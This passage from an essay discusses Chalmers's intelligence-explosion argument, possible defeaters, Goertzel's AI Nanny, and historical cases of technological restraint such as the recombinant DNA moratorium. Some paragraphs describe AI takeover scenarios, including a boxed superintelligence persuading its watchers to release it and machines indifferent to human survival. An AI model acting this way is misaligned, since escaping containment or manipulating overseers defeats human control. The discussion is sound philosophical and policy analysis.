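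A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied his argument. Suppose people train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this, and Chalmers suggests why. Someone who teaches 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the pupils' brains set a limit that teaching can't remove. AI designers might escape that limit because they can redesign the pupil. But the proportionality thesis asserts that redesign will keep producing gains, and that claim needs separate evidence. Cunningham and colleagues' attempt to measure how much AI research gains from better AI is roughly the right kind of evidence, although their estimate is imprecise.

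Chalmers thought that the prospects for an explosion might depend largely on this thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to the symposium on his paper focused on it. As a fallback, he argued that machines could be much faster than people even if they could never be much cleverer. A machine that did in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years would be far beyond us in practice.

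### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles by what goes wrong. Structural obstacles limit how far the ability to build better machines can grow. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might fall just short of being able to build anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns might diminish as in the halving series. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit of what is possible, and he takes diminishing returns most seriously.

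A correlation obstacle would mean that the ability that grows isn't one we care about. Machines might keep getting better at programming, and at building better programmers, without getting better at science or at making peace. Chalmers expects enough abilities to grow together to make an explosion interesting, but he considers it an open question how far this goes, and he finds it easier to believe of science than of happiness. He adds that a brilliant designer could create happy systems without being happy itself. It would still have to choose to create them. So anyone who hopes an explosion will make people wiser or happier is assuming more than that it will make machines cleverer.

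With manifestation obstacles, the ability exists but nobody uses it. The causes may be situational, such as a nuclear war, a technological accident or a shortage of energy or money. They may also be motivational. As the singularity approaches, most people might not want to build such machines, or governments might use legal, financial or military means to stop them. Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious kind, and motivational defeaters the most likely. He also thinks it "far from obvious" that there will be any defeaters at all.

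### A conclusion that depends on what people want

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and was unimpressed. In a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that a defeater could apparently be anything. In that case, the argument amounts to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

In Chalmers's paper, though, a defeater only stops intelligent systems from using an ability they already have. If nobody can build a machine cleverer than a person, or if the gains fade after a few generations, no defeater is involved and one of the premises is false. Chalmers is therefore making a substantial claim about what people and their machines will be able to do.

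In a footnote, Chalmers assumes only that people will do something if they are able to, are motivated enough and are in reasonably favourable circumstances. If we put this in place of "absent defeaters", his conclusion becomes roughly that there will be superintelligence within centuries if those who can build each new system want to enough, and no disaster or shortage stops them. The inevitability is therefore conditional, and it depends partly on what people want.

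Anyone who argues that we may as well build an intelligence explosion because it is coming therefore relies on a prediction that already assumes people will want to build it. Such a prediction gives no one a reason to build it, just as a restaurant owner's prediction of a full house on Friday, provided enough people want to eat there, gives no one a reason to book a table.

A refusal at any of the 49 generations would stop the series. Suppose each generation has an independent 98% chance of somebody going ahead. The chance that all 49 go ahead is then 0.98⁴⁹, or about 37%. If capability doubled with each generation and there were only seven, the chance would be about 87%, because there would be fewer opportunities to refuse. These figures are only illustrative. Real decisions would not be independent, because whoever approved the twelfth generation would probably approve the thirteenth. A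 refusal might also last only a few years.

People would also make only the early decisions directly, since machines would build the later machines. Chalmers allows that an AI+ might refuse to build a successor, either because its designers made it reluctant or because it saw that a successor would not serve its interests. He suggests that designers could give early systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, study them, and then decide whether to continue. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits that it is far from foolproof.

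People may also find it harder to keep refusing as the machines improve. Chalmers recommends keeping early systems in a simulated world from which they can't act on ours. But the people watching could let them out, and he thinks a superintelligent system that wanted to leave would find a way to persuade them, for example by pointing out how many lives it would save in the coming months. Such a system could remove a motivational defeater by changing what people want, so people who intend to refuse should do so before they talk to one.

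### Whether one determined machine would be enough

Chalmers also considers the reply that a single AI+ that greatly values creating even greater AI+ might be enough to lead to AI++, however reluctant other people and machines are. He grants that this may be correct if that machine is the first AI+. If others come first, they might control it and prevent AI++.

The answer does not show that an explosion is inevitable, because it starts from a machine that people would have to build. They could refuse to build AI or AI+, or make sure that the first AI+ does not want successors. Even if it did want them, it might fail to build them. By definition it need only be slightly cleverer than the cleverest human, and a person that clever could not run a chip factory against everyone else's wishes. Thousands of copies could do more, but they would need computers that somebody else owns. The machine's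 successors would also have to want successors of their own, and Chalmers warns that values may not survive from one generation to the next.

The answer does show how thorough prevention would have to be. Suppose 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of producing such a machine. The chance that at least one of them does is about 64%. To rule out an explosion forever, people would have to ensure that no developer ever produced such a machine, or that other systems always contained it. Chalmers doubts that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. But prevention that eventually fails may still work for generations, and the condition for an explosion is not met during that time.

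### Good, bad and disputed outcomes

If people can refuse a singularity, they need to know whether they should. Chalmers asks how good a world with AI++ would be in both an agent-relative ("subjective") and an agent-neutral ("objective") sense. A few outcomes are easy to judge. Ending disease and poverty would be good, and destroying all sentient life would be bad. It would be at least subjectively bad if machines subjugated human beings.

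People disagree about whether other outcomes would be good. Many people, though not all, would welcome immortality for themselves and perhaps for the world. Some would mourn the rapid loss of human traditions, while others would not mind. Replacing humans with machines might be subjectively bad but, on some views, objectively good. Great scientific progress seems good in itself but could have bad consequences. Chalmers suggests that living through an intelligence explosion might be bad for people however it ended, because of constant competition and instability, or because some intellectual work would seem pointless.

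A forecast can reduce uncertainty about facts, but not about values. We don't know whether superintelligent machines would leave any worthwhile research for people to do, and more evidence about the machines might help answer that. People also disagree about how bad it would be to have nothing left to discover, and they might still disagree even if they knew exactly what the future would be like.

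The machines' values would matter too, and a machine could be dangerous without being hostile. If a powerful machine valued scientific progress but was indifferent to human existence, Chalmers would not expect humans to survive in the long run. He contrasts David Hume's view, that a perfectly intelligent being could have any values at all, with Immanuel Kant's, that a fully rational being is also moral. If Kant was right, and intelligence goes with this kind of rationality, an intelligence explosion might bring a "morality explosion" that made the machines benign. Tipler needed something like this to be true. Chalmers thinks it is possible but leans towards Hume.

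Chalmers declines to say whether an explosion would be good or bad overall. This is reasonable, given how many of the facts and values are in doubt, but it means his advice doesn't settle whether to pursue one. He recommends basing the first AI+ on human minds if possible, giving other systems values friendly to humans, and going slowly. Someone who wants an explosion and someone who fears one could both follow these recommendations.

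Of the possible outcomes for humans, Chalmers prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. From a self-interested point of view, he rejects extinction, expects isolation from the machines to appeal to few people, and thinks that living among them as inferiors would threaten the significance of our lives. He thinks integration would probably mean giving up the biological brain in the long run.

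### Choosing what nobody can foresee

Integration would change the people who choose it, perhaps beyond recognition, so they may be unable to judge it beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses smaller choices of this kind in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. We can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and some also change what we care about. Having a child often does both, and Paul's more fanciful example is becoming a vampire. The usual way to choose rationally is to estimate how good and how likely each outcome is. Paul argues that we can't do this for a transformative experience if the estimate depends on what the experience would be like for us. She suggests choosing instead by asking whether we want to discover who we would become.

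Other philosophers have replied that ordinary decision theory can handle such choices. Richard Pettigrew treats uncertainty about how good an experience would be like any other uncertainty, by assigning a probability to each possible value and taking the weighted average. Suppose someone thinks that, if staying as she is counts as 0, uploading her mind to a computer has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −5. The average is 4, so she should upload. Elizabeth Harman has argued that people can also rely on testimony. A childless person can learn a good deal about whether parenthood would be good for her from the many parents who have described it.

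Pettigrew's method gives an answer for any set of numbers, but it doesn't supply the numbers. If the chances in the example were 30% and 70% instead, the average would be −0.5 and she should stay as she is. For parenthood, testimony helps to choose between such estimates, but nobody has yet become superintelligent, so there is no testimony about it. Later reports might not settle the matter either, since the process might have changed someone's preferences so that she sincerely praised the result. Chalmers sees a related danger in machines that satisfy our values by changing them.

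Despite Paul's problem, we can still weigh some outcomes of an explosion in the ordinary way. We have a reason to avoid extinction without knowing what it is like, and a patient with cancer has a reason to want a cure without imagining a superintelligent mind. The problem is greatest for anyone who defends an explosion by the wonders of a transformed existence, because nobody can yet evaluate that part of the outcome.

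Her own suggestion also works better for one person than for everyone. Someone who wants to discover what she would become may have a good enough reason to take a risk with her own life. But an explosion would also transform people who don't share her curiosity, and it is not a reason she can offer them. Voluntary steps would avoid some of this difficulty, because a few people could try a modest enhancement and others could see how they fared. A fast explosion would not allow time for this.

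### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed buying that time by building a machine somewhat more intelligent than people to hold back anything more powerful. The machine would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it. Within 200 years, a number he admits is somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI. He hopes that people would have worked out by then what kind of singularity they want.

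Goertzel's *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a contribution to the symposium on Chalmers's paper, presents the Nanny as one plausible way a motivational defeater could arise, temporarily or permanently. People would still be refusing to build superintelligence, but a machine would enforce their refusal.

Goertzel's case rests on five premises. First, people cannot practicably halt the exponential advance of technology. Second, as technology advances, small groups can do more damage with fewer resources. Third, human beings become less able to monitor those groups as it advances. Fourth, a Nanny would be much easier to build than a machine that could be trusted to launch a good singularity. Fifth, a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable, which Goertzel says is a value judgement. The first premise must mean that people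 cannot halt technology without the Nanny's help, because the Nanny is supposed to hold back the most important technology of all for two centuries.

Chalmers objects that the Nanny would be obsolete by the time it was finished. A machine with all these safeguards is much harder to build than an ordinary one of equal intelligence, so developers who skipped the safeguards would already have more intelligent machines. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but Chalmers doubts that such a project is feasible. He also fears that a single breakaway group could make the outcome worse than if nobody had attempted the project.

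Goertzel acknowledges that the plan would need either one party to impose the Nanny on everyone else or unusual cooperation between the most powerful governments. He expects cooperation to get easier once leaders see the risks. But governments that could agree to build the Nanny, and keep every rival project behind it until it was ready, would already have achieved a temporary halt. They would have to reach that agreement without the Nanny's help, though it might then make the agreement last longer.

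Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raise a different problem, summarised in *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong. They suggest that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably keeps goals that are good for humans. Goertzel thinks the Nanny would be much easier to build, because it would not have to preserve its goals while redesigning itself into something vastly more intelligent. That is an advantage, but the goals would still be hard to specify. A machine that misinterpreted "abolish involuntary death" while it controlled the world's robots could do great harm without altering itself. Goertzel would tell it to stay open to the suggestion that it had misinterpreted its goals, but he concedes that it might misinterpret this instruction too.

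### Prinz's argument that we are doomed already

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) replies to Chalmers that we may have little left to choose. He argues that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, a singularity would probably have happened already. He draws on Bostrom's simulation argument, in which superintelligent beings could run enormous numbers of simulated worlds, so simulated people would far outnumber unsimulated ones and we are probably simulated. Prinz then suggests that our creators would destroy us before we built an AI++ that could threaten them. Fortunately, in his view, Chalmers's reasoning has problems.

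Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but not with Prinz's prediction of doom. People already leave simulations running overnight and collect the statistics in the morning, and superintelligent beings might run millions of universes in the same way. They would have little to fear from unobserved simulations, since the main danger comes from systems that can influence an observer. If most simulations are like this, ours probably is too, and our creators have no reason to end it. Both this reply and Prinz's prediction depend on guesses about beings far more intelligent than we are.

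Even if Prinz were right about the creators, this doom would be conditional. They would act because we were about to produce AI++, so a civilisation that stopped well short of it would give them no such reason. Prinz adds that people may destroy themselves first in more ordinary ways, such as through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers accepts this possibility, since he claims only that there will be a singularity absent defeaters, and such a catastrophe would be a defeater.

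## Joy's proposal to give technologies up, and the record of restraint

Chalmers thought refusal was the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he did not argue that people should refuse. Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had argued for refusal ten years earlier. In his April 2000 *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, he asked people to consider relinquishing robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), which meant choosing not to develop these technologies even though they could.

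A common reply is that nobody gives up a useful technology, or at least not for long. We can check this claim against history.

### Joy's reasons

Joy took much of his forecast from Kurzweil. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, a newspaper account of the essay, quotes Joy as saying that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That is twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months. Kurzweil welcomed what such power would make possible, but Joy worried about who would be able to use it.

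In the twentieth century, building weapons of mass destruction often required large-scale work, such as processing uranium, or knowledge and facilities that few people had. In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, an October 1999 talk, Joy called this a great advantage. He expected the new technologies to be small and portable, so small groups could use them. In the essay he wrote of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", because attackers would need know-how but no rare materials.

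Self-replication made this worse, because an engineered germ or a microscopic machine that copies itself can spread from a single release, while a bomb explodes only once. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one would become nearly 17 million within a day. Joy applied similar reasoning to robots. He thought that once people had built an intelligent robot, it would be a small step to a robot species that made evolved copies of itself.

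Joy also thought the experience of the scientists who built the atomic bomb showed that researchers must take personal responsibility for their work before it gains momentum. Scientists have met at the Pugwash Conferences since 1957 to discuss arms control, and Joy said these meetings began about fifteen years too late. That would put the right date around 1942, when the Manhattan Project was starting. The project's history supports him. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Joseph Rotblat, who had left on grounds of conscience a few months earlier, was a rare exception.

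Joy feared an arms race because, once begun, it would be "very hard to end", which is a reason to refuse the technologies before it starts. He did not claim that anything was inevitable. But his premises also make refusal harder to enforce. If a small group needs only knowledge to use the technologies, governments cannot stop it by guarding a mine or a factory.

Some of Joy's forecasts were wrong. He thought a breakthrough in "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years, but this has not happened. He also expected that none of the three technologies would need large facilities, but the most advanced AI currently needs enormous ones. In that respect, AI is more like nuclear weapons, which Joy thought were easier to control.

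### Kurzweil's narrower refusal

Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) objected only to Joy's remedy. He asked whether we should tell millions of people with cancer that we are cancelling all bioengineered treatments because somebody might misuse the same techniques. He thought giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. He also predicted that banning a broad field would drive the work underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would monopolize the expertise.

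Others thought that enforcing relinquishment would be worse than letting it fail. The philosopher Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercion would turn into a "frightening dystopia". Kurzweil later similarly argued that enforcing a broad ban would require a totalitarian government.

The argument about cancer is good, and anyone who proposes a broad ban has to weigh the patients it would leave untreated. The argument about economic suicide is weaker, because Kurzweil was describing what is inevitable for a single agent. A company that gives up a profitable technology alone may well fail, but if its competitors give it up too, it need not lose ground to them.

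He was probably right that some people would continue in secret, where neither ethics nor regulation would restrain them. But a researcher in hiding has trouble buying equipment, hiring colleagues and publishing results, so a ban can slow a field even if it doesn't stop it.

Kurzweil did want some relinquishment, which he called "fine-grained". He supported a proposed guideline from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which engineers would never build physical things that can replicate in a natural environment. He also mentioned a ban on replicators that carry their own instructions. In an alternative design, which the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle calls the Broadcast Architecture, a replicator has to get its instructions from a secure central server, which can withhold them.

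Banning only replicators would sacrifice much less than giving up nanotechnology, and it would leave most researchers with little reason to evade the rule. It would not stop terrorists, though, since people who would break a ban on nanotechnology would also break a ban on replicators. To counter them, Kurzweil relied on surveillance and on defences like those against computer viruses. He estimated that the damage viruses do is less than a thousandth of the benefit computers bring. But engineers built those defences by learning from successful attacks, and no one could learn from an attack that killed everyone.

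A similar rule for AI, which Kurzweil did not propose, might allow AI for medicine and science but forbid machines to design their own successors. People could then refuse an intelligence explosion while keeping many of the benefits that Kurzweil did not want to lose. The rule would be hard to write because the same programming skills serve both purposes.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Some feared that they might create a new disease, because they were putting the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses,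 including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that their request might mean abandoning some worthwhile experiments.

Nobody had the power to enforce this request. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied. The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules.

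The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, issued the rules in July 1976. The riskiest work required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Some experiments required bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed laws, but none passed. The NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that even companies without NIH funding complied voluntarily. As evidence accumulated that the dangers were small, the NIH relaxed many of the rules.

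So scientists did postpone a very useful technology, without a totalitarian government and apparently without driving it underground. They did not lose its benefits either. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin, one of Kurzweil's examples, which companies make with recombinant DNA.

But the scientists paused their work for only a few months, and they expected to resume it once they had agreed on precautions. Many of them also knew each other, and they depended on the same funders. The moratorium is good evidence that researchers can pause, but it offers little evidence about whether they would stop permanently if the danger turned out to be real and required it.

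### Cloned and edited babies

Human reproductive cloning has come closer to being given up for good. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many governments banned human cloning, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against it. The United States has no federal ban, but some states have their own. Nearly thirty years after the sheep, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person, although a company linked to a religious sect claimed in 2002 to have done so.

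Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that a person's descendants inherit the change. In 2015, soon after the editing tool CRISPR made this practical, scientists called for restraint. *Trust in Science* notes that they closely followed the pattern of the 1970s, moving from informal discussion to a published letter and then to a conference. Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who signed the 1974 letter, also signed one of the 2015 calls. Many countries already had laws against germline editing, and the US Congress used its spending bills to stop the drug regulator from even considering proposals for it.

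This restraint lasted about three years. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Regulators and most of his colleagues found out after the girls were born. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

One determined researcher was therefore enough to break the rule, as Joy might have predicted. But the rule survived. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, China tightened its laws, and other laboratories did not rush to copy him. The consensus may be weakening, since several American start-ups announced in 2025 that they wanted to develop embryo editing.

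*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) cites the genetic modification of people as an economically valuable technology that countries barely pursue, even though it would make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to abstain. But countries have less reason to pursue it than this suggests. A government that edited embryos today would wait more than twenty years for them to become adults, and nobody knows how to edit an embryo to produce a better engineer. Few people want to be cloned, and parents who want to avoid passing on an inherited disease can often select an unaffected embryo instead of editing one.

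### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. States began signing it in 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 states as parties. The treaty has no system for checking whether members comply, and a state that suspects another of cheating can do little more than complain to the UN Security Council.

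The Soviet Union began breaking the treaty almost as soon as it signed. It greatly expanded its weapons programme in the 1970s, employing tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that officially made drugs and vaccines. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992, after a senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain.

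This is the best evidence for Vinge's premise that someone else will always go ahead. One of the most powerful governments in the treaty violated it, and other countries could not prove the violation for well over a decade. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of the programme who defected in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, an excuse that inspections might have removed.

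Vinge's conclusion does not follow even here, though. The United States had destroyed its own stocks and did not rebuild them, although it suspected the Soviet Union of cheating. Imperiale and Casadevall write that there has been no documented case in fifty years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. The treaty may deserve only part of the credit, because germs are unreliable weapons that can infect the side that uses them, and the most powerful members could rely on nuclear weapons instead. Those who wanted only to avoid germ warfare got most of what they hoped for, but the treaty would have been a failure if a single secret programme could have destroyed the world.

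### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins are built almost entirely from left-handed molecules, and DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might escape the predators and immune systems that control ordinary bacteria, because these often recognise their targets by shape. It might then spread through the environment and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

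The scientists recommended that nobody try to create a mirror cell without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. They did not object to research on mirror-image molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs. This is much like the fine-grained relinquishment Kurzweil proposed, applied to something that replicates itself. Some of the scientists had been working towards creating mirror cells and had stopped.

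Scientists and funders have so far enforced this restraint themselves. It has lasted less than two years without being broken, but the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so nobody could have broken it yet. Hardly anyone would lose money by abstaining, either. The case is still encouraging in one respect, because researchers identified a danger well before they could create it and began to give up the work, which Joy thought the atomic scientists had failed to do.

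### Two surveys of restraint

Four cases that fit the argument may not be typical. AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, looked for more through its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. A case counts if someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but gave it up because it would have harmed others. The group investigated three cases in detail and lists the rest only as "plausible" in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

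AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* describes the three:

- Geoengineering, in the form of particles that reflect sunlight, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year in reduced warming and cost about a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the experiments it would need.
- Nuclear power would have saved some countries tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned it, and safety regulation made American plants about ten times as expensive to build.
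- In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards and medical norms stood in the way.

Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, credits social norms for the decisions to forgo such large sums, especially when regulators back those norms. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules might not have survived the scandal. Norms can also change quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

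The biggest doubt, which AI Impacts itself raises, is whether anyone was strongly tempted. Giving up a trillion dollars in benefits to the world is easier than giving up ten billion in private profit. No company can charge for a cooler climate, because everybody benefits from it, and the makers of covid vaccines would not have earned much more by selling them two months earlier.

*Paths Untaken* (2022), which the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas wrote for the legal site Verfassungsblog, draws on a much longer list. In an online comment, Maas put it at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed investigation. He reports that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, which weakens Max More's complaint that nobody has prevented their spread. The United States, Britain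 and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, and the physicist Edward Teller's proposed bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

Other items on the list are not examples of deliberate restraint. English builders did without mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but poor batteries were probably a major cause. These cases count against the idea that technology advances by its own force, but they don't help much in judging whether people can turn down something they badly want.

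Maas adds that such lists are probably too short. People remember the weapons that somebody built and rarely hear about the others. When they do hear of an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it would never have worked. He is right about this bias, but a list that relies on the motives people gave can also be too long, because danger sounds like a better reason for stopping than lack of money.

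### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace wrote her 2022 essay for people who already feared that AI might kill everyone. For years, she wrote, many of them had tried to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious, which she thought was a double standard. Her main claim was that people had rejected slowing down without much thought. She only tentatively guessed that some attempts would be worthwhile.

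She mainly argued against the idea that AI is an arms race, in which each side must build because the other will. She tested this with a simple game in which two players each have ten units of wealth and can pay one unit to build a weapon. If only one player builds, that player takes everything the other has. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built than if both did.

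Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that both players lose everything. Your average result is:

| | The other player abstains | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| **You abstain** | 0 | −10 |
| **You build** | −1 | −6 |

You should now do whatever you expect the other player to do. If both expect restraint, restraint is stable, and neither gains by cheating.

With Grace's numbers for the arms race, whatever the other player does, building is better if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and abstaining is better if it is above 90%. Between the two, each player does best by copying the other. But her game treats losing everything to a rival as no better than extinction. If extinction meant losing 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45% to about 8%. The upper one would stay at 90%, because if the other player builds, you face the danger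 anyway.

The figures, including the 8%, are invented, but the exercise shows why two governments that both fear extinction might still race. Each would gladly abstain, but only if it trusted the other to do the same. For that they need a credible assurance, which is much less than a world government. Grace adds that if China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, as is often said, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down.

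In a more detailed model, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits its rival. Even if unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival spends nothing on safety, the best strategy in this model is to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a better chance of winning. Grace admits that the models are crude and that other plausible numbers reverse the answer, but they are enough for her purpose because her opponents took the race for granted.

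Grace is less persuasive on how easily people would agree to avoid dangerous AI. She compares it to not eating sand, which the whole world manages without a treaty because nobody wants to eat it. The comparison works only if people believe that AI would probably destroy them. But she reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, and plenty of people would take that risk for a large enough prize.

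### Why AI may be harder, and why it may be easier

AI offers more profit than most of the technologies that people have given up, and perhaps more military advantage than any except nuclear weapons. Maas observes that countries and companies have found it easier to abandon long, uncertain projects that had nothing to sell along the way, but AI companies sell each new system, and the income helps pay for the next. He adds that restraint has been easier when a single institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it, and he thinks these conditions are weak or absent in AI. AI Impacts notes that the taboo on geoengineering held back a small field at an early stage, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI.

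An AI project should, however, be easier for inspectors to detect than a biological one. The Soviets could hide their programme in drug institutes because the same fermenters make vaccines and weapons. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Governments could track the chips from the factory, as they track enriched uranium.

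Inspectors could find the chips without learning what they are used for. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would therefore need access to records of the work, or devices on the chips that report it, and companies and armies would resist both.

The advantage may also fade. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about three times as efficient every year. If that continued for five years, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need only about 400. A halt would slow this trend, because researchers need large computers to test new algorithms, but might not end it. Control over chips could therefore make a delay easier to enforce than Joy expected, but a permanent ban could become harder to enforce each year.

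AI Impacts raises another problem: most past restraint was useful even if it partly failed. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that stops half of its plants removes about half the risk. If a single AI system could endanger the world, a ban that stopped 99 projects out of 100 might not be enough.

### Delay and permanent refusal

People have repeatedly delayed technologies that they or others wanted. They delayed recombinant DNA for months and nuclear power for decades, through funding rules, laws, professional norms and fear of scandal, usually without any worldwide authority. So nobody can dismiss the idea of delaying AI by saying that such delays never happen. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are further examples, though they were brief and partial.

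Delay can do harm. According to Grace, US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. But even a temporary delay can be very valuable, and Grace complains that people treat it as no delay at all. In an extra year or two, researchers might learn to make AI safer and hostile governments might reach an agreement, provided they use the time. She concedes that some safety research may be possible only with more advanced systems, in which case a pause just before the dangerous stage would be more useful than an earlier one.

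Any refusal of a technology that still holds could end tomorrow, so the record can show how long refusals have lasted but not that any is permanent. One of Maas's examples is Japan's restriction of firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, which he says lasted 250 years, although historians dispute how strict it was. Japan was then largely closed to foreigners and at peace. Foreign warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades the country had a modern army.

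Even a very reliable refusal to build a technology will probably fail if it has to last long enough. A refusal with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five hundred. The yearly risk may fall as a norm becomes habit, or rise as the technology becomes cheaper and more people can build it in secret.

The success of restraint also depends on whether anyone has built the technology yet. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent innovation much more easily than they can prevent proliferation. Few countries can bring together the capital, skilled people and prospect of profit needed to invent something, but copying it is far easier once the designs exist and everyone can see what it does. Inventors often reach the same idea independently, so one person's refusal seldom delays it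 for long. But few countries can build the first machine that starts an intelligence explosion, and a refusal that they all joined beforehand would have better prospects than one that began after the machine was running.

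## Bostrom and Jones on whether the gamble is worth it for people now alive

If people can delay superintelligence, they also need to know what harm the delay would do. Anyone who dies of a disease that superintelligence would have cured is a victim of the delay, much like those who died of strep A because there was no vaccine. Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate how much danger would be worth accepting to save such people. His argument gives a reason to want a singularity that would hold even if one were easy to refuse.

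### The comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. A healthy person who plays roulette risks a life that was otherwise fairly safe. Bostrom thinks we are more like a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will certainly die soon without it. About 170,000 people already die every day. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

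The two sentences describe different disasters, because people who die of old age usually leave others behind. Bostrom sets that difference aside by taking the person-affecting view, which leaves out future generations. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether we live in a simulation. In his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", he counted future people too and concluded that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. He has known for some time that the person-affecting view favours speed, because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book, already lists this point, and the 2026 paper adds numbers to it.

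### The break-even risk

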